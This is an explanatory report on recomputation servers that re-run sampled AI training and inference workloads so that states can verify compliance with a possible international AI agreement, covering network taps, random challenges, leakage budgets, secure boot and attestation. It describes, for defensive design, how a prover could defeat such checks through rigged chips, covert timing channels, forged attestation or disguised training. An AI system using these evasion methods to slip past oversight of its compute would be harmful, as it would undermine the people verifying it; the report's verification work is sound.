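# Security and reproducibility requirements for servers that re-run AI workloads to verify an agreement

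## What a recomputation server is for

A recomputation server repeats a piece of AI work that a data centre's operator says it has already done, so that inspectors can compare the new result with the one on record. Researchers have proposed using such servers to check an international agreement under which states would limit the AI they train or run and let each other verify compliance. No such agreement is in force.

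Most AI computing is either training or inference. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference uses the finished model to produce outputs such as a chatbot's answer. At the largest scale, both take thousands of specialised chips. Most proposals for checking AI start from the hardware because inspectors can count and guard chips, which is hard to do with data or algorithms.

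### Why rivals would want computing checked

States may refuse to limit their AI programmes when they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players both do worse because neither can rely on the other to cooperate. It gives the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example of a way out. The United States and the Soviet Union could conclude that treaty partly because new methods of verifying missiles had made more deals realistic.

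Computations are harder to monitor than missiles, because a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are calculating. Inspectors can test a company's public products, but they learn nothing that way about a model the company keeps for itself. They therefore need the owner's help, yet no owner will let a foreign inspector read everything, because the records contain model weights, code, customers' conversations and, where armies or intelligence agencies use the chips, state secrets. A recomputation server is meant to solve this problem by taking in the secret records and releasing only a short verdict.

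How closely a verifier needs to examine AI workloads depends on the agreement's rules. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives some example rules. Developers would have to register models during and after training, get approval before using them even internally, and keep them away from listed uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya expects totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, to be too coarse for checking rules like these. An approved model can do forbidden work without changing any total, so the verifier needs evidence about individual computations.

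The prover is the party that owns the chips and makes claims about their use, and the verifier is the party that checks those claims. Baker and colleagues take both terms from computer security. Under a treaty between two powers, each state would be the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. Cankaya assumes the worst case for both roles, in which the prover is a government working with all its companies to try to break the rules undetected, and the verifier is a similar alliance trying to use the inspection to steal the prover's secrets.

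### How the idea developed

The first detailed proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), concerned training. It suggested that AI chips should from time to time record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and that the developer should keep a transcript of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and have the developer show that the transcript led to those weights. They could test this by repeating parts of the run. The paper also proposed that states track the supply of chips, so that nobody could build up an unrecorded stock.

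*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) placed the re-running in a data centre secure enough for all parties to trust, and called this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues then worked out how to extend the method from training to large-scale inference. They made it one element in a scheme of six overlapping layers of verification, which also includes whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Harack and colleagues similarly proposed pairing simple monitoring hardware in the data centres with a "mutually verified data center" for the confidential analysis. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort.

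Much of this is still only proposed. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced a determined attacker, and Cankaya published the 2026 design as a draft for experts to correct. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing.

Diplomacy is further behind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither includes any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the emergency notification mechanism was not yet operational in mid-November. After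 the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, the American side said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government had explained how that would work in practice.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's draft gives the clearest account of what the server would do, following a single inference request through the whole check. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease. The question reaches a group of perhaps a few hundred chips over an optical cable, and the answer returns over the same cable as tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. A network tap on the cable copies the passing traffic. The tap is deliberately simple and cannot separate one message from the next, so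 its copy mixes the lease question with file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' questions.

The tap computes a hash of each slice of traffic. A hash is a short, fixed-length string calculated from data of any size, and it changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash or find different data with the same hash. The tap also adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature shows which device issued the hash and that nobody has altered it since.

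Only the signed hashes go to the verifier. Each hash is a commitment that fixes what the record was at that moment without revealing it. The prover receives the same stream of hashes through a passive glass splitter and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else. Cankaya does not let the tap send timestamps, since their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each side makes its own record of when a hash arrives.

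The prover keeps the traffic or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest explaining what the traffic is, for example that a particular sequence of hashes is the answer to a particular request. The computation that the manifest describes, together with its inputs, program and outputs, is called a declared workload. Nothing further happens to most declared workloads.

Later, perhaps after weeks, the verifier picks a few hashes at random and issues a challenge, which requires the prover to open the matching records. One of them covers the lease. The challenge travels over a one-way link to the recomputation server, which is in a sealed environment inside the prover's building. The prover must give the server, not the verifier, the original traffic and the model's weights. It must also describe how the computation ran: the hardware model, the software versions, how the work was split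 between chips and how many requests they processed together. The server needs these details because processors round numbers differently under different conditions, and small rounding differences can spoil the comparison even when the prover is honest.

The server first hashes the traffic again. If the result differs from the commitment, or the prover cannot produce the record, the prover fails the challenge. If the hashes match, the server reassembles the customer's question, loads the declared model and computes an answer. Cankaya would hide the recorded answer from the fast chips that do this computation and leave the comparison to a small separate device, because a compromised chip with access to the expected answer could return it without running the model.

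Further software then screens the workload. It might check that the model is on the approved list, or look in the question and answer for signs of a forbidden use. In Cankaya's design, several machines with different owners carry out the whole procedure side by side, and nothing leaves the room unless their results match. The verdict that leaves is as short as possible. It may contain only the challenged hashes if all is well, or point to the hashes of the suspicious records if not, so the verifier never sees the question or the answer.

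A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret than a missing record. The prover may have lied about the workload or the conditions in which it ran, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. Disagreement between the machines in the room is ambiguous in the same way, and Cankaya proposes that it should block the verdict and start an investigation. The draft does not define the investigation, on the ground that this is partly a political question.

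### What a match proves

A match shows that the declared program produces the recorded output from the declared input. Strictly, it does not show that the prover's chips ran that program, because a slightly different computation could have produced the same text. This matters when inspectors add up chip use, because a prover that ran a less demanding computation than it declared has chip time left for other work. Cankaya proposes that the prover also commit to some intermediate numbers in the calculation, which a different computation would be less likely to reproduce.

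Baker and colleagues split the verification of an AI agreement into four subgoals, and much of that verification remains after a successful re-run.

| Subgoal | Question | What a re-run contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Did the declared workloads happen as declared? | Direct evidence for the records drawn, and statistical evidence for the rest |
| 1B | Did the declared workloads obey the rules? | Nothing by itself, though the server can apply further tests to the opened record |
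| 2A | Did the declared chips do any undeclared work? | Part of the answer, once inspectors compare confirmed work with the chips' traffic or capacity |
| 2B | Do undeclared chips exist? | Nothing |

A developer could truthfully declare that it had trained a forbidden model, and every re-run would match the declaration. Subgoal 1B therefore needs its own tests, and someone has to decide what those tests should look for.

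For subgoal 2A, Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for chip-hours. Ten thousand chips running for a 30-day month supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If workloads that pass sampling checks account for 7 million of those, only 200,000 are left for anything secret, and the inspectors can ask whether that is enough for a violation. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a network tap for the links between a data centre and the outside world. They acknowledge that it would not stop a hidden computation, but it should make the results very hard to get out, because anything sent over those links leaves a hash that the prover may have to explain.

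A recomputation server cannot help with chips that the verifiers don't know about. Finding those takes inspectors, supply-chain records and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat will target whichever of the four subgoals is least well guarded, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. Even perfect recomputation would add little to an agreement that had no means of finding a secret data centre.

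### An opponent who fears being caught

Re-running everything would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier can check only a sample. Whether a sample is enough depends on the opponent. Cryptographers traditionally designed for two kinds: the semi-honest party, who follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and the malicious one, who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) defined a third kind between them, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They thought this fairly described many companies, politicians and diplomats, for whom being caught would be too embarrassing.

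Under Aumann and Lindell's definition, a protocol has a deterrence factor ε, greater than 0 and at most 1, if any strategy that could cheat successfully with probability *p* leads to detection with probability at least ε × *p*. If ε is one half, a strategy that would otherwise be certain to work has at least an even chance of being detected. Cheating can still succeed under this definition. Aumann and Lindell proved their results for protocols in which parties jointly compute something from private inputs, so the treaty proposals adopt their model of the adversary but not their theorems.

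Random challenges work well against such an opponent because the prover has to commit to every record before it knows which ones the verifier will open. Each false record is another chance to be caught, and a violation large enough to matter usually needs many. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing a prover who misreports one record in a thousand, however much work the data centre does. Detection doesn't have to be certain, because they consider a prover deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from the violation, a detection chance slightly above one in ten should be enough.

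The assumption does not fit every situation. A state that is ready to abandon the agreement openly has no reason to fear exposure. A random sample will almost certainly miss a violation that consists of one forbidden answer among billions. Deterrence also weakens if the prover can pass off a mismatch as a malfunction, which makes the ambiguous results described above strategically important. Deterrence protects the verifier much better than the prover, because detecting a theft later does not make the stolen information secret again. Cankaya therefore allows almost no leakage from the server to the verifier, while accepting that a prover might smuggle a little data past the taps.

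### What each side needs to know about the server

All of this assumes that the server works as intended. The verifier has to know that the server re-ran the model, since a program that printed "match" every time would look the same from outside. The prover has to know that the server is not storing the weights for someone to collect. Computer makers already offer three features that address these concerns in ordinary data centres.

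Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage of software runs only if it is signed with an approved key. It is meant to keep a machine from starting with an unapproved operating system or unapproved firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. The manufacturer usually does the approving, though Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that power to a verifier.

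Attestation lets someone check remotely what device a machine is and what software it has loaded. The machine signs a report of both with a secret key held in its hardware. The recipient checks the signature and compares the report with what the parties agreed.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area inside a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so even the machine's operator cannot read the code and data in it. It can also attest to what it is running. Two parties can therefore agree on a program, send it their encrypted secrets and receive only the output.

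All three shift the need for trust to the chip, its manufacturer and anyone who has the tools and access to tamper with it. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, and with a TEE it includes a complicated commercial processor. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of the technology. Cankaya advises the field to stop looking for a processor that two rival powers would both trust.

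## Deciding who must trust the server, and for what

If no single chip will satisfy two rival powers, whoever specifies a recomputation server has to decide which side relies on it and for what. They can start with what each side stands to lose. The verifier's worst outcome is a forged match, in which the server confirms a workload that never ran, while the prover's is the theft of its model weights, program code or users' conversations.

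### Six properties

A prover could forge a match by loading a program that approves everything, running the right program on a chip built to return false results, or swapping the server for a copy after the inspectors leave. It could also leave the server alone and blame every mismatch on rounding error. To rule these out, the verifier needs a server that runs known software, executes it correctly, reveals tampering and produces reproducible results.

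The prover's weights could be stolen if the checking program stored them for later collection, a hidden circuit transmitted them by radio, or someone encoded them in the verdict. The prover therefore needs the server to keep inputs secret and restrict its output. Like the verifier, it also wants to know what software is running and to be able to detect tampering. It has its own reason to want reproducible results, since a faulty re-run would make an honest prover look like a cheat.

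| Property | What it means | Who needs it | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct execution | The server really performs the declared computation | Verifier | Hardware the verifier made itself, or agreement between machines with different owners |
| Known software | The parties can tell which program is running | Both | Secure boot and attestation |
| Secrecy of inputs | No outsider can read the weights, code or user data | Prover | Encryption, trusted execution environments, isolation from outside networks |
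| Restricted output | Only the agreed verdict leaves | Prover | A fixed message format, one-way links, a copy for the prover of everything sent |
| Reproducible results | An honest re-run gives the recorded answer | Both | A record of the hardware model, software versions and number of requests processed together; a fixed order of addition |
| Detectable tampering | Interference leaves evidence | Both | Guards, cameras, seals, random inspections |

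Each property needs its own mechanism. Attestation can correctly show that the agreed program is loaded even when the chip miscalculates. A server can keep its inputs encrypted and still leak them through its output. Cankaya describes a rigged machine that deliberately returns a wrong result, so that the cross-check fails and no verdict leaves the room. The missing verdict gives the verifier one bit of information. With 256 such faults, the machine could leak a typical encryption key. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree beforehand on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

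The table requires only that tampering be detectable because nobody knows how to make it impossible. Cankaya thinks full protection against a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future and may never be possible. Cankaya would keep the server under constant watch by cameras, sensors or guards from varied backgrounds, with seals as an extra layer. Detection is enough against an opponent who fears exposure, though such an opponent can practice on a replica of the server at home and attack the real one only with a method that has already worked.

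### A server the verifier trusts

This report uses "trusted replay" to mean re-running workloads on a server that the verifier trusts because it built the server from chips made in its own country and installed its own software. This makes it much easier, at least for the verifier, to ensure that the server executes workloads correctly and runs known software. The server holds the weights, the low-level code and the full list of operations, so the verifier can learn exactly which program turned the input into the output and apply any further test the parties have agreed on.

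Inspectors who have a program may still be unable to tell what it is for. A developer could disguise training code as inference, or use a training method that no inspector has seen before. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. The parties could allow only simple programs, such as a fixed sequence of operations of limited length, or accept some false alarms. They could also approve particular code and weights in advance, so the server would only have to confirm that the workload used them.

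Input secrecy and restricted output become the hard properties to guarantee, because a rival's machine now processes the prover's secrets. Cankaya calls this a "dealbreaker" unless the prover can confirm at all times exactly what enters and leaves the machine. Reproducibility may also suffer. If the verifier won't use the prover's brand of chip, its own hardware has to imitate how that chip rounds numbers, which slows each re-run.

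### What a slow leak can carry

Physical isolation can reduce information leaks but cannot easily stop them all, because radio emissions, sound and fluctuations in the power supply can all carry a signal. Cankaya considers keeping such covert channels below kilobits per second much more achievable than eliminating them. Whether a leak of one kilobit per second is acceptable depends on the size of the secret.

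A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending it out of the building at 1,000 bits per second would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. Researchers have compressed weights about sixteenfold with little loss of ability, after some further training, which would cut the time to 16 years. They guess that a hundredfold is feasible, which would cut it to two and a half years.

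An algorithmic secret is far smaller. The idea behind a better training method might fit in a few kilobytes of text, and a private conversation is often no longer. At 1,000 bits per second, four kilobytes (32,000 bits) would leak in 32 seconds.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Time at 82 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model, 8 bits each | 8 trillion | about 250 years | about 3 years |
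| The same model compressed sixteenfold | 500 billion | about 16 years | about 10 weeks |
| Algorithmic secret of 20 kilobytes | 160,000 | under 3 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Algorithmic secret of 4 kilobytes | 32,000 | 32 seconds | under half a second |

The faster rate in the table comes from an ordinary network cable. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, quotes a calculation by Lee and colleagues that packet timing alone can carry up to 81,913 bits per second on a one-gigabit-per-second link, even if the packets' contents are harmless. A limit on message contents alone therefore doesn't stop information from leaking through timing, so the prover also has to control when messages leave. In Cankaya's design, the prover's own equipment receives each message as light, converts it to an electrical signal and sends it out again in batches or at random moments. The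 verifier gets a copy of what the prover forwarded, to check that only the timing has changed.

These figures support Cankaya's near-zero tolerance for leaks to the verifier, since even a few bits from the server room could matter. But the room can be small, possibly three racks, so the parties can guard it far more strictly than a whole data centre.

### How the AI Futures Project would use it

The most prominent plan to rely on trusted replay is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a long scenario that the research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China lead an agreement to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In their announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe the scenario as a recommendation rather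 than a prediction.

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they were doing. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing that matters for AI sits in large data centres that states could declare. They estimate that the verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

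The servers would help ensure that chips set aside for inference are not secretly training. Training across many racks needs a very fast internal network to exchange updates, so the plan is to physically remove that network. The plan also calls for periodically wiping the racks' memory and placing taps on the remaining cables. A replay server would then run approved inference code with approved weights on a sample of the recorded inputs and check that this reproduces the recorded outputs. One of the plan's authors confirmed that only the verifier would need to trust this server.

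An outside critic of these proposals objected that the arrangement would probably leak algorithmic secrets and sensitive user data, even if the weights were too large to steal. The author agreed that this was a potential problem, but replied that the default version of the plan makes most of this information public anyway, so the danger is greater in less open versions. The author also suggested treating it as an open research question how far the prover could limit covert output from such a server.

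A company that has published its training methods loses little if a server leaks them, but publishing research does not protect a customer's medical questions or an army's use of the same chips. Relying on openness also requires governments to accept it along with inspections. A negotiator who wanted only inspections would still face the whole leakage problem.

David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded in the post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. If a treaty to pause training had been signed then, data centres would probably have had to shut down until the tools allowed them to reopen.

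### A server only the prover trusts

Another option is untrusted replay, in which the prover builds and runs the server and the verifier treats it as a sealed box with unknown contents. Keeping the inputs secret then takes almost no extra work, because only the prover's machines handle them. Output is also easy to restrict, because the verifier needs to receive only commitments to the inputs and outputs. However, the verifier cannot tell which model the server contains or whether it runs the declared program.

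A party outside the server can still measure the size of its input and output on the cable, and can calculate an upper limit on the computing used by multiplying the number of chips by the running time. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) argues that these measurements are enough to rule out a large training run.

Their idea is to look for a property that inference has naturally and large-scale training lacks. A workload is compartmentalised if the prover can divide its recorded traffic into pairs, each consisting of an input *x* and an output *y*, such that:

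- every *x* is smaller than a fixed limit;
- every *y* is smaller than a fixed limit;
- computing *y* from *x* never takes more than a fixed amount of computing.

To test this, the prover commits to a frozen package of model weights and inference code. The verifier then picks recorded pairs (*x*, *y*) at random. For each pair, the server starts from the frozen package, receives *x* and must reproduce *y* exactly. If it succeeds, the verifier can conclude that some computation within the limits leads from *x* to *y*, without knowing what that computation was.

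Ordinary inference passes easily because a request a million tokens long is about 2 megabytes of input, and everything else needed to answer it is already in the package. A training run on a trillion tokens, which is 30 to 100 times smaller than modern runs, would need about a million times as much input and computing as that request.

A cheat might try to split the training run into steps, each no bigger than a chatbot request. But every training step changes the weights, and the next step has to start from the changed weights. These are not in the frozen package, so the prover would have to supply them as input. For Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the weights and the other numbers that training keeps between steps come to roughly 10 to 20 terabytes. Compression would help the cheat, but it would have to shrink this data by a factor of 5 to 10 million to fit it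 into the 2-megabyte request.

The size limits also make sampling more effective. If the server re-runs one pair in a thousand, a prover can expect to submit about a thousand false pairs before the server catches one, and a thousand small computations are not enough to produce a frontier model.

Some of the six properties become harder to provide. Results have to be reproducible bit for bit, since any tolerance would give the prover room to hide information in the outputs. The verifier also has to be sure that the traffic entering the box matches what the taps recorded, which probably requires a small hashing device that both sides can trust. And the box must not already contain the recorded answer, or it could return *y* without computing anything.

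Wiping the server's memory before each session would deal with that last problem, if the prover could prove it had done so. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Storage drives cause most of the delay. Cankaya estimates that wiping only the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, so a recomputation server built without internal drives would be much easier to clear.

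The larger weakness is that the verifier learns too little to detect a forbidden model answering ordinary questions or an approved model helping with fraud, since both workloads are compartmentalised. The person who answered the leakage criticism, and who helped write the AI Futures Project's plan, was very interested in this approach but worried about how it could confirm that a data centre used only approved weights. Untrusted replay therefore suits an agreement that bans large training runs and does not restrict inference. It could not enforce Cankaya's example rules about which models may run and what people may use them for.

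Reuter and colleagues claim that no data centre could pass their test while training a frontier model, even with algorithms designed to defeat it. Few outsiders have examined this claim so far. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan found Reuter and colleagues' proposal promising but had not yet worked out whether it succeeds.

If it does, the server might become optional. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on the same idea but does not re-run anything. It proposes dividing a data centre into small groups of chips, capping each group's outside traffic at a level high enough for inference but too low for frontier training, and sending every request to a randomly chosen group. The random routing is meant to stop a cheat from spreading one training run across many groups. This design would avoid nearly all the requirements in the table, and the verifier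 would learn even less about what the chips were doing.

### A server both sides trust

A machine that both parties trusted would be the easiest to use. The prover would hand over its secrets, the verifier would believe the verdict, and neither would have to watch the other's equipment. Arms control has produced machines like this for simpler tasks. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads that runs jointly developed software on simple, fully inspectable hardware. It takes in secret radiation measurements and gives the inspectors only a yes-or-no answer.

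According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals would both trust, and have failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips. The difficulty is proving that a chip has no hidden flaw. Re-running a large language model takes far more complicated hardware than these minimal chips.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the alternatives still require trust, but in different parties. A trusted execution environment is fast, but both parties must trust its maker, and China might suspect an American chip company of giving an American data centre the secret keys needed to forge reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also judges that the versions on AI chips need more research and development before they are fit for this purpose. Running the same job on several machines works as long as at least one of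 their owners is honest, so Cankaya's design has servers with different owners check one another.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the server. They are cryptographic proofs that a computation gave a certain result, and anyone can check them without seeing the secret inputs. However, they take a lot of computation to produce. In the fastest language-model result Cankaya cites, one AI chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Three thousand such proofs, close to the number of challenges in Cankaya and colleagues' sampling example, would occupy that chip for about four weeks. That is feasible, but leading models are much larger. The proofs also work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet found a practical way to make them reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly. Cankaya treats them as a possible replacement for the server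 room if they mature.

### Where to put the server

Cankaya proposes a sealed room inside the prover's own data centre, so the confidential data never leaves the premises, even in encrypted form. But every monitored data centre then needs such a room, and each room is another place where the verifier's equipment might leak data.

The verifier has reservations about this arrangement too, because its machine would sit in a rival's building, run on the rival's electricity and be surrounded by the rival's staff. Cankaya lists secure power supply and how to install each side's devices among the unsolved problems. The location of the verifier's end of the link is also undecided. It could be a small verifier-run station in or near the prover's facility, which would make it harder for the prover to intercept messages.

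A shared site would serve many data centres from one heavily guarded building, much as Scher and Thiergart envisaged. Guards from several countries could watch it together, and the parties would have only a few rooms to inspect. But data would have to travel to the site, and anyone who copied the encrypted traffic could keep it indefinitely. The encryption would therefore have to hold for as long as the secrets mattered. A break-in could also expose several developers' secrets at once. Cankaya notes that this option would need a secure transfer protocol, and asks which one the responsible authorities would accept.

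Either kind of site can borrow from existing security engineering. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes protecting AI models from the most capable states through strict partitioning, one-way data links and mathematical proofs that components behave as specified. It concludes that such facilities can be built today with proven technologies. A recomputation room has the additional problem that some of its machines may belong to the state from which the prover is protecting its models.

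The number of sites will probably decide whether to put a server in each data centre or use a shared site. A guarded room for the server in each data centre is a modest expense if an agreement covers a few dozen very large ones, and provers don't have to send out their most valuable files. If the agreement extends to hundreds of smaller data centres, guarding every room to the necessary standard may be harder than protecting the data on its way to a shared site.

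## Establishing what software the server runs

Guards and seals can show that nobody has opened a recomputation server, but not which program it is running, so both parties also need evidence about the software. That evidence has to start when the machine powers on, because the software that loads first controls everything that loads after it.

### Every programmable part

The program that re-runs a workload depends on several others. Firmware sets up the hardware, a boot loader starts the operating system, and drivers let the operating system use devices such as the AI chip. Corrupt software at any of these levels can pass false information to the software that relies on it. For example, a modified driver could return numbers that the AI chip never computed.

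An AI server also contains several smaller computers, each with its own firmware.

| Part | What it does | What corrupt software there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Runs the operating system and the checking program | Change the verdict or copy anything in memory |
| Accelerator (the AI chip) | Does the model's arithmetic | Return false results or keep part of the weights |
| Network card | Sends and receives data | Hide information in the timing of messages |
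| Management controller | Restarts the machine and updates firmware remotely, even when the main processor is off | Install different firmware after an inspection |

The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification from an industry group that publishes data-centre equipment designs, covers all changeable firmware in a server, including the management controller's. The parties can reduce the firmware they need to check by leaving out components. For example, they could omit the management controller if the circuit board works without one, since a server in a guarded room has little use for remote management.

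### How secure boot works

Secure boot checks each program before it runs. The Open Compute Project describes the first steps, which other software can then repeat up to the workload:

1. The manufacturer builds a small program into the chip's read-only memory, where nobody can change it. Someone also burns the hash of a public key into the chip's fuses, which are permanent once set.
2. When the machine powers on, this first program copies the public key and the first piece of changeable firmware from storage into the chip's internal memory. An attacker then can't swap the firmware between the check and the start.
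3. The first program hashes the copied key and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature on the firmware.
4. The firmware starts and checks the boot loader, which in turn checks the operating system.
5. The operating system checks the drivers and the workload program before it runs them.

Ordinary secure boot may stop before it checks applications, but Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, notes that the chain of checks can extend to them. A recomputation server needs the whole chain because the application at the end of it produces the verdict.

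If the firmware fails its signature check, the server can look for a backup copy, but that copy has to pass the same check. Otherwise an attacker could damage the approved firmware on purpose to make the server load something else.

Ruiloba Portilla points out that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, so the server doesn't have to hold any secrets. Whoever signs the software keeps the matching private key. The Open Compute Project suggests using that private key only to sign a list of working keys, which are then used to sign the firmware, so the most valuable key can stay offline nearly all the time.

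### Why the verifier also needs measured boot

Secure boot gives no evidence to anyone outside the machine that it ran, so a server with it switched off may look the same as one with it switched on. It also accepts any program with a valid signature, including older versions with known flaws.

Measured boot keeps a record of what loaded. Before each program starts, the software already running hashes it and adds the hash to a protected register:

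new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next program)

Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious driver can't erase the entry that another program made before the driver started. Anyone who knows the approved programs and their order can calculate the final value and compare it with the server's.

However, measured boot doesn't stop any software from running. According to the Open Compute Project, the recorded hashes are normally checked after the software has run, and by then a malicious program could already have altered the firmware of another component. The verifier needs secure boot to keep unapproved software from starting, and measured boot to learn which approved version started. The Open Compute Project also requires devices to be able to attest to their secure-boot settings, so the verifier can check whether secure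 boot has been turned off.

### One attestation exchange

Attestation delivers these measurements to the other party in a form that nobody can alter on the way. A user of NVIDIA's developer forum outlined the exchange for one of the company's AI chips in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. Applied to a recomputation server, it would go as follows:

1. The party doing the checking sends the server a fresh random number, or nonce.
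2. The AI chip signs a report containing its measurements and the nonce, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
3. The checking party obtains the chip's certificate, which links the matching public key to the manufacturer. It follows the chain of certificates up to one it already trusts and confirms that nobody has revoked any of them.
4. It checks the signature and the nonce. A report that someone saved before changing the software would contain the wrong number.
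5. It compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

Only then would the prover release the keys that decrypt its model weights.

For its own products, NVIDIA publishes the list used in the last step. An Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wiki page shows entries for AI-chip drivers and firmware, network-card firmware and switch firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several of the company's network devices that can attest to their own software.

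*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organisation MITRE, requires more than hashes. The report must also show that the firmware is no older than an agreed version and that debugging has been off since the machine started. Debugging features let engineers inspect a chip's internal state, which may include secrets.

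Someone could also cheat by forwarding the nonce to an honest server and passing back its genuine report. Spina and colleagues address this by tying the report to the connection's encryption key, so the recipient knows it is talking to the machine that produced the report. In a server with eight AI chips, each chip must supply its own report, and the whole server fails the check if any chip does. The nonces for the AI chips and the main processor come from the same inputs, which prevents anyone from substituting a report from another session.

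### Tying the key to the software

If a chip has one fixed signing key, a verifier must trust its firmware to report accurately what software is running. DICE, a method from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, makes the key depend on the software. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) uses DICE in Caliptra, an open-source security block that manufacturers can build into processors, AI chips and network cards.

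The chain starts with a secret unique to the device. At each stage of the start-up, Caliptra computes roughly:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next program)

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key as input. Each stage derives a signing key from its secret and certifies the next stage's key. It passes the next stage a new secret but not its own. If someone changes one bit of the firmware, the new secret and signing key change, and the old certificates no longer match. In Caliptra, the secrets also depend on whether debugging is on, so a verifier cannot mistake a chip in debugging mode for one in normal use.

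In Caliptra 2.0, each certificate carries a conventional signature and one designed to resist quantum computers. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge the conventional signature.

### Who checks the report

Commercial customers often leave the checking to an online service. In Intel's description of a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA chip, each company's service checks that company's hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the company's service receives the evidence, fetches the approved values and returns a signed result.

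This would not suit a recomputation server in a sealed room, which should have no connection to a company's cloud. It would also mean trusting the manufacturer to answer honestly every time, as well as to have made the chip properly. Spina and colleagues describe an alternative in which customers check the certificates themselves, up to the manufacturer's public root certificate. The parties could keep copies of the certificates and approved values in the room and bring in updated revocation lists through a one-way link.

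Attestation reports also leave the server, so they could leak the prover's secrets. Many signature methods use a random number, and a rigged chip could choose that number to encode a few bits of a secret. Spina and colleagues propose checking the reports inside or next to the protected environment and publishing only a signed result. The parties could also complete the attestation before the prover loads any confidential data, when the server has nothing to leak.

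### What an agreement must add

On commercial servers, the manufacturer usually signs the firmware and the buyer decides what else to run. Under a treaty, neither the prover nor the verifier can be allowed to change the software alone.

Existing hardware designs come close to this. The Open Compute Project describes devices that require signatures from both the manufacturer and the customer, with neither able to override the other. It also forbids manufacturers from keeping master unlock keys. A chip with Caliptra can store a hash of the owner's key in its fuses and will then reject firmware that is not signed by both the manufacturer and the owner.

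The prover and verifier could share the owner's key using threshold signing, an established cryptographic technique that splits a signing key so that all its holders must take part in each signature. Each party could then veto new software, and the manufacturer could not install any without them. Listing both parties' keys as owner keys would probably not work, because Caliptra's list is meant to let an owner replace keys, not to require several signatures.

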